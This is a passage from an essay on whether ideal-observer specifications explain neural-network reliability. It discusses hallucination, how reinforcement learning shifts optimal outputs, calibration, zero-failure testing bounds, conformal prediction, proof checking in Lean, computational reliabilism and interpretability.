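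The theorem also doesn't cover copied myths, which the paper discusses only informally in a short paragraph. A lack of data doesn't explain every mistake either. The language model DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them reliably. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and attribute the difference to the models. Hallucinations are not inevitable for every system. One that answered only from a database of questions and answers, and otherwise responded "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own summary of the research, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still does so.

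### Later training changes the ideal

Most chatbots get further training after learning to predict text. In one method, people compare answers and the developers reward the model for the kind people prefer. In another, a program checks the answer, for example by running the model's code. Both replace the log loss on text with a reward, so they change which outputs are ideal.

A common version maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. If p(y) is the original model's probability for an answer y and r(y) is its reward, the best new probability is

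π(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model acts like a prior and the reward like evidence. In the brain example, suppose the true answer earns 1, the myth earns 0 and β is 0.5. The truth then rises from 30% to 76%. If the people judging the answers believe the myth and reward that instead, the myth rises from 70% to 95%. Both results are ideal for their rewards, but only one is any use to someone asking about the brain.

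Without the penalty for departing from the original model, the ideal is the answer with the highest expected reward. Suppose one answer to a maths problem has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Under the log loss, the model should give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under a reward for correct answers, it should always give the first, since choosing between them in those proportions would be right only 52% of the time. After such training, the probability that a model gives an answer may no longer indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. In results that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

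An analysis based only on next-word prediction is therefore incomplete for these models. McCoy and colleagues draw the same conclusion from o1, which did well on reasoning tasks but still favoured probable text. They say a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization applied to a system. Outsiders often can't do this, because companies don't publish the details.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

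Researchers can also use an ideal observer to teach a language model. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, released in 2025 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Their model recommends flights to a simulated user over several rounds and has to infer from the user's choices how much the user cares about features such as price and duration. The researchers designed the users, so they could write a Bayesian assistant that updates its probabilities for every possible set of preferences.

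Ordinary language models fell far short of this assistant and improved little after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then trained them to imitate its recommendations, including the mistakes it makes when it has little evidence. The trained models came much closer to the ideal and did better than models trained on the flights the users actually preferred.

Imitating a teacher who makes mistakes works better than learning from the right answers. Suppose 70% of users who have made a certain set of choices prefer the cheaper flight. Ten correct answers might then include seven cheap flights and three fast ones, with nothing in the evidence to explain the difference. The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight all ten times. The log-loss proof implies that a model could eventually learn the right probabilities from correct answers alone, but the assistant's recommendations show the best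 response to the evidence more clearly.

The improvement transferred to hotel recommendations and online shopping. This is useful because a Bayesian assistant would be much harder to write for products with ordinary descriptions. But the evidence is weaker there, since better recommendations show that the training helped, not that the model is close to the ideal.

On the flight task, this experiment meets Danks and Eberhardt's condition more directly than ordinary training does. The researchers calculated the ideal recommendations and trained the models on them, so the norm helped cause the behaviour.

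### Whether a specification only redescribes the training

Griffiths and colleagues defend a general role for ideal solutions. They argue that symbolic systems, such as grammar, logic and programming languages, remain useful for describing the problems that both people and neural networks solve. This claim concerns Marr's computational level. How networks solve these problems belongs to the algorithmic level, and they may do so without using symbols internally.

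One piece of reported evidence that networks can handle such problems is that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. The model therefore wasn't just copying whole structures, yet its sentences mostly obeyed the rules of grammar. A grammar describes what these sentences have in common, which a list of the training sentences would not do. But the same models make factual errors, so a grammar explains only part of what makes an answer good.

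The opposing view is that a specification recovered from the training text and objective only redescribes them. If a language model's problem is "predict this text", it adds little to say that the model predicts well because it is close to the ideal for that problem. We already knew that training reduced its loss on the text. We also can't check how close the model is to the ideal, because nobody can calculate the ideal.

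This objection works against a specification that researchers use only to describe success after the fact. It is weaker against McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments, where they used the Bayesian argument to predict that a model would change "owl" to "own". Someone who knew only the training text and objective would have needed much the same argument to make that prediction.

The finding that language models do better on common tasks is weaker support for the ideal-observer explanation. Any learner that improves with practice should do better on tasks it has seen more often, so we don't need a prior or a likelihood to predict this. The training text and objective also can't fully explain how a model handles new cases, because that depends on its inductive bias too.

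### What partial specifications explain

We can state some properties of the ideal without knowing all of it. One is calibration. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a model gives a probability of 80% should be correct. If a model is calibrated on a certain kind of question, that explains why acting only on its confident answers leads to few mistakes, but not where its knowledge comes from. A weather forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but these forecasts are little help in deciding when to take an umbrella.

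Calibration also depends on what the probabilities refer to. The model that gives the brain myth a probability of 0.7 is calibrated to what people write, although the statement is false. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating different confidence thresholds and checking whether the model answers only when it is likely enough to be right to meet each threshold. This measures calibration to the truth and doesn't require the model to output a probability.

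Coherence is another partial requirement. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a model gives them 0.7 and 0.5. Whatever the ideal probability q is, the two errors, |0.7 − q| and |0.5 − (1 − q)|, add up to at least 0.2, so at least one of the answers is wrong by 0.1 or more. We can therefore put a lower limit on the model's shortfall without deriving the ideal. The martingale test of language models works similarly. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a model that gave the myth a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3 would be coherent.

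A fuller explanation is possible when a subtask is known. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) argues that a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, should contain the information an ideal predictor needs from the words so far. As a tractable case, it uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model in which each document mixes several topics and each topic has its own typical words. The study found that language models encode the topic mixtures this statistical model infers, in both artificial and natural documents.

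Suppose "dose" makes up 1% of the words in a medical topic and almost none in a sports topic. In an article that is half medicine and half sport, the ideal predictor for this statistical model gives "dose" a probability of about 0.5%. If a language model tracks the mixture of topics, that tracking helps explain why it uses medical words in the right places. But the evidence for tracking comes from probes, which can't establish that the language model uses the mixture. The statistical model ignores word order, so it can't explain why a sentence is grammatical or determine whether a recommended dose is safe.

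## Establishing reliability without an ideal observer

Nobody has derived an ideal observer for recommending safe doses, but a pharmacist can still check a language model's recommendations, because checking them requires only a criterion for correctness. The strong thesis is about explaining reliability, but a defender could extend it to claim that nobody should rely on a network without knowing how its answers compare with the best possible ones. Several common ways of establishing reliability count against this extended thesis, though each works only under certain conditions.

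### Tests without failures

Suppose the pharmacist checks 300 recommendations, chosen at random from the cases in which doctors will use the model, and finds them all safe. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.049. A model that fails at least 1% of the time would get a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so the pharmacist can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other large samples the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this rule for drug trials in which nobody observed a particular side effect. It also tells researchers to check how thoroughly the trials looked for side effects. If the pharmacist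 overlooks half of the dangerous recommendations, the bound doubles to 2%.

Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harmful output in one of every 1,000 trials would still have a 73% chance of producing none on a test of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts, but the largest test set in the paper's review has 2,100. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models using evaluations of a million school maths problems. On one type of problem, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At those rates, a test of 300 problems would have a 77% chance of finding no failures by either model.

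The bound applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) used four language models to translate descriptions in ordinary language into SysMLv2, a formal language for describing engineered systems. All 604 cases ended without errors, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate for that mixture of models. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, the bound for each model would be about 2%.

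The test cases must also play no part in choosing the model. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that this requires using a test set only once. Suppose a company tests 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and keeps any that handles 300 cases without failing. If the models' failures are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that most research on deep networks has relied on a few popular data sets, including CIFAR10. Researchers who know of earlier results on these data sets can't use them as fresh tests of a new design.

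Scorzato also argues that we can't deduce anything from an unchanged distribution without further assumptions about it. This goes too far, because the calculation for 300 cases works for any distribution, provided the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. But Scorzato is right that it is hard to know when that condition stops holding. Physicists can usually state where a theory applies in terms of measurable features, and withhold predictions elsewhere. The developers of a deep network don't choose the features it uses, so they can't easily say which changes will matter.

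### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

A low average failure rate doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each new case, with a guarantee about how often the sets will contain the right one. It works with any network.

Suppose the car network gives "model" a probability of 0.69 when the background is blurred and 0.03 when it is sharp. An engineer takes n labelled photographs that played no part in training. Each one gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the score in position

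k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up

For a new photograph, the set contains every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 photographs in the original proportions, the 720 real cars with sharp backgrounds score 0.03 and the 180 model cars with blurred backgrounds score 0.31. The 80 real cars with blurred backgrounds score 0.69, and the 20 model cars with sharp backgrounds score 0.97. The threshold is the 951st lowest score, 0.69, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.31. A photograph with a sharp background gets only "real car", and one with a blurred background gets both labels. In this collection, the sets contain the right label for 98% of the photographs.

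The guarantee requires the new photograph to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 photographs are equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the threshold. A network with random outputs would get the same guarantee, but its sets would usually contain both labels. The ideal observer helps explain why some sets must contain both labels. Even the ideal observer is right for only 90% of the photographs when it gives one label for each, so no method with the same evidence can reach 95% by always giving one label.

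The guarantee holds only on average. The sets in the example omit the correct label for only 2% of all the photographs, but these include every model car with a sharp background. Coverage would also fall with a phone camera that keeps every background sharp. Every set would then contain only "real car", so if 20% of the photographs showed models, coverage would be 80%.

### Checking every answer

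People can sometimes check every answer instead of estimating how often the answers are right. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checked Coppola's theorems, applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search produced the proof. Even if a language model finds a valid proof for only one theorem in 100, people can rely on the proofs that pass.

People can rely on a formal statement that Lean has checked, but it may not be the statement they meant. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero in Lean, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers. A person has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended one.

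The SysMLv2 study used a similar method, in which language models revised their descriptions until a check against the rules of SysMLv2 found no errors. The 604 successes are good evidence that this process ends in a valid description, but a valid description can still describe the wrong machine.

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists often don't need to understand a network, because they use it to find ideas that they then justify by other means. For example, mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection seemed likely. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the predictions and found three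 that mattered most, which helped them formulate a conjecture. The validity of a proof of such a conjecture doesn't depend on how accurate the network was.

According to Duede, a network's opacity does matter when people treat its output as the finding. Duede gives protein folding as an example, while Scorzato lists it among the uses where people can verify the output by other means. Both can be right, depending on whether a laboratory measures the protein's shape before using the prediction. Scorzato adds that an independent check may be impractical when a system has to act immediately. Checking a network's answers also doesn't show how many cases it missed, which matters if a bank uses the network to find illegal payments.

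### Computational reliabilism

People often rely on computer programs with too many steps for anyone to check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this practice for computer simulations with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to making espresso, where a good cup today makes another good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable.

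Durán and Formanek identify four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. Verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematical model and its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result.
3. The history of successes and failures with such methods.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

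These sources have to be reliable too. If a simulation starts from random positions, for example, its results depend on the random-number generator actually producing random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and uses it to criticize a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. The network classified about 1,850 identity photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is its AUC, which means that the network ranked a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing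 that someone is a criminal because of facial features.

This conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow easily from Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. Most of the outputs on those photographs apparently were true. Durán replies that reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and doubts that the network would do as well on a larger, more varied collection. So whether the network is reliable depends on which range is appropriate, and we can't determine that range from past success.

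Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism assumes what it is supposed to provide. Its appeal to history and expertise works best in a field that already has settled standards for using a method, but neural networks often disrupt those standards. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the theory assigns reliability to the computer alone, even though the beliefs also depend on the user. Suppose a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits looks again. The same output can lead to an unreliable belief in the officer and a reliable one in the engineer.

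They also think that how reliable a process needs to be depends on the stakes. The expected-loss rule gives the required reliability from the losses caused by each kind of error, without an ideal observer. For example, if acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as ignoring a right one, acting is worthwhile only if the answer is right more than about 91% of the time.

### Predicting where success will end

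The best reply in defence of the ideal observer is that tests and track records don't show where a model stops being reliable. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues found that a vision network recognized vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough. No number of successful tests with upright buses would have shown whether the network could recognize an overturned one.

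Such gaps will be common if Freeborn is right that a network's knowledge usually comes in locally reliable pieces. Success on one kind of case would then be weak evidence of success on another. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 1,000 of the test population. A test of 300 cases drawn from that population would include no such case 74% of the time, yet a user who meets mostly such cases would find the model useless.

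Even a partial specification can predict some failures. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network really labelled 95% of both groups correctly. About 730 of their photographs showed criminals and 1,120 showed non-criminals, so about 93% of the people it labelled "criminal" would have been criminals. In a city where 1% of people are criminals, Bayes' rule gives only 16%. Among 10,000 people, the network would correctly label 95 criminals but also label 495 innocent people "criminal". We can make this prediction from the prior and the two error rates without knowing what the best possible classifier would do.

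### Mechanisms and mistaken specifications

Looking inside a network can also show where it will fail. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. Researchers later found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

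This is an alternative to the ideal observer, but the two overlap. Words visible in a picture often appear in the text beside it, so an ideal predictor of that text would also use them. Someone who thought about the training problem might have suspected the weakness without examining CLIP's internals. Researchers still needed the internal evidence to learn how CLIP itself used the words.

As with the network that counts coin flips, though, knowing the mechanism isn't enough to explain success. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. In principle, we could deduce any output from a network's parameters and its input, but deducing that the network will output "real car" doesn't show that the photograph is of a real car.

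An ideal observer can make matters worse if its specification is wrong. In the ridge example, the variances were 1 for sight and 4 for touch, and the ideal weights were 0.8 and 0.2. Assuming independent errors, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.12

An engineer who relied on the derivation would expect a 20% improvement over sight alone but get a 12% deterioration. A direct test of the combined estimates would have revealed this. Better calculations within the specification wouldn't help. Scorzato notes that Bayesian methods can compare models within a class but can't estimate the probability that the assumptions behind the class are true.

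### What each kind of evidence supports

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence allows someone to make about a network.

| Evidence | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 random cases | With 95% confidence, it fails in fewer than about 1% of such cases | The cases are independent, played no part in choosing the network and represent its future use |
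| Conformal sets with 95% coverage | On average, at least 95% of the sets will contain the right answer | New cases are exchangeable with the old ones |
| A proof that Lean accepts | This formal statement is proved | The statement means what its readers think it means |
| A good track record and expert approval | People have reason to rely on it for this purpose | The record and the experts' knowledge cover the same purpose and similar users |
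| A tested account of the mechanism | It will respond to certain new inputs in a certain way | The account also holds for those inputs |
| A close match with an ideal observer | Little improvement is possible with this evidence | The specification describes the actual environment |

Combining a specification with internal evidence can greatly reduce testing. Testing each of the earlier 1,000 combinations of priors, costs and cameras on 300 cases would take 300,000 cases. If the specification identifies these three parts, and internal evidence shows that each can change without disturbing the others, an engineer could test the 30 settings separately with 9,000 cases in total. But if the parts do affect one another, the network could pass all 9,000 and still fail on an untested combination.
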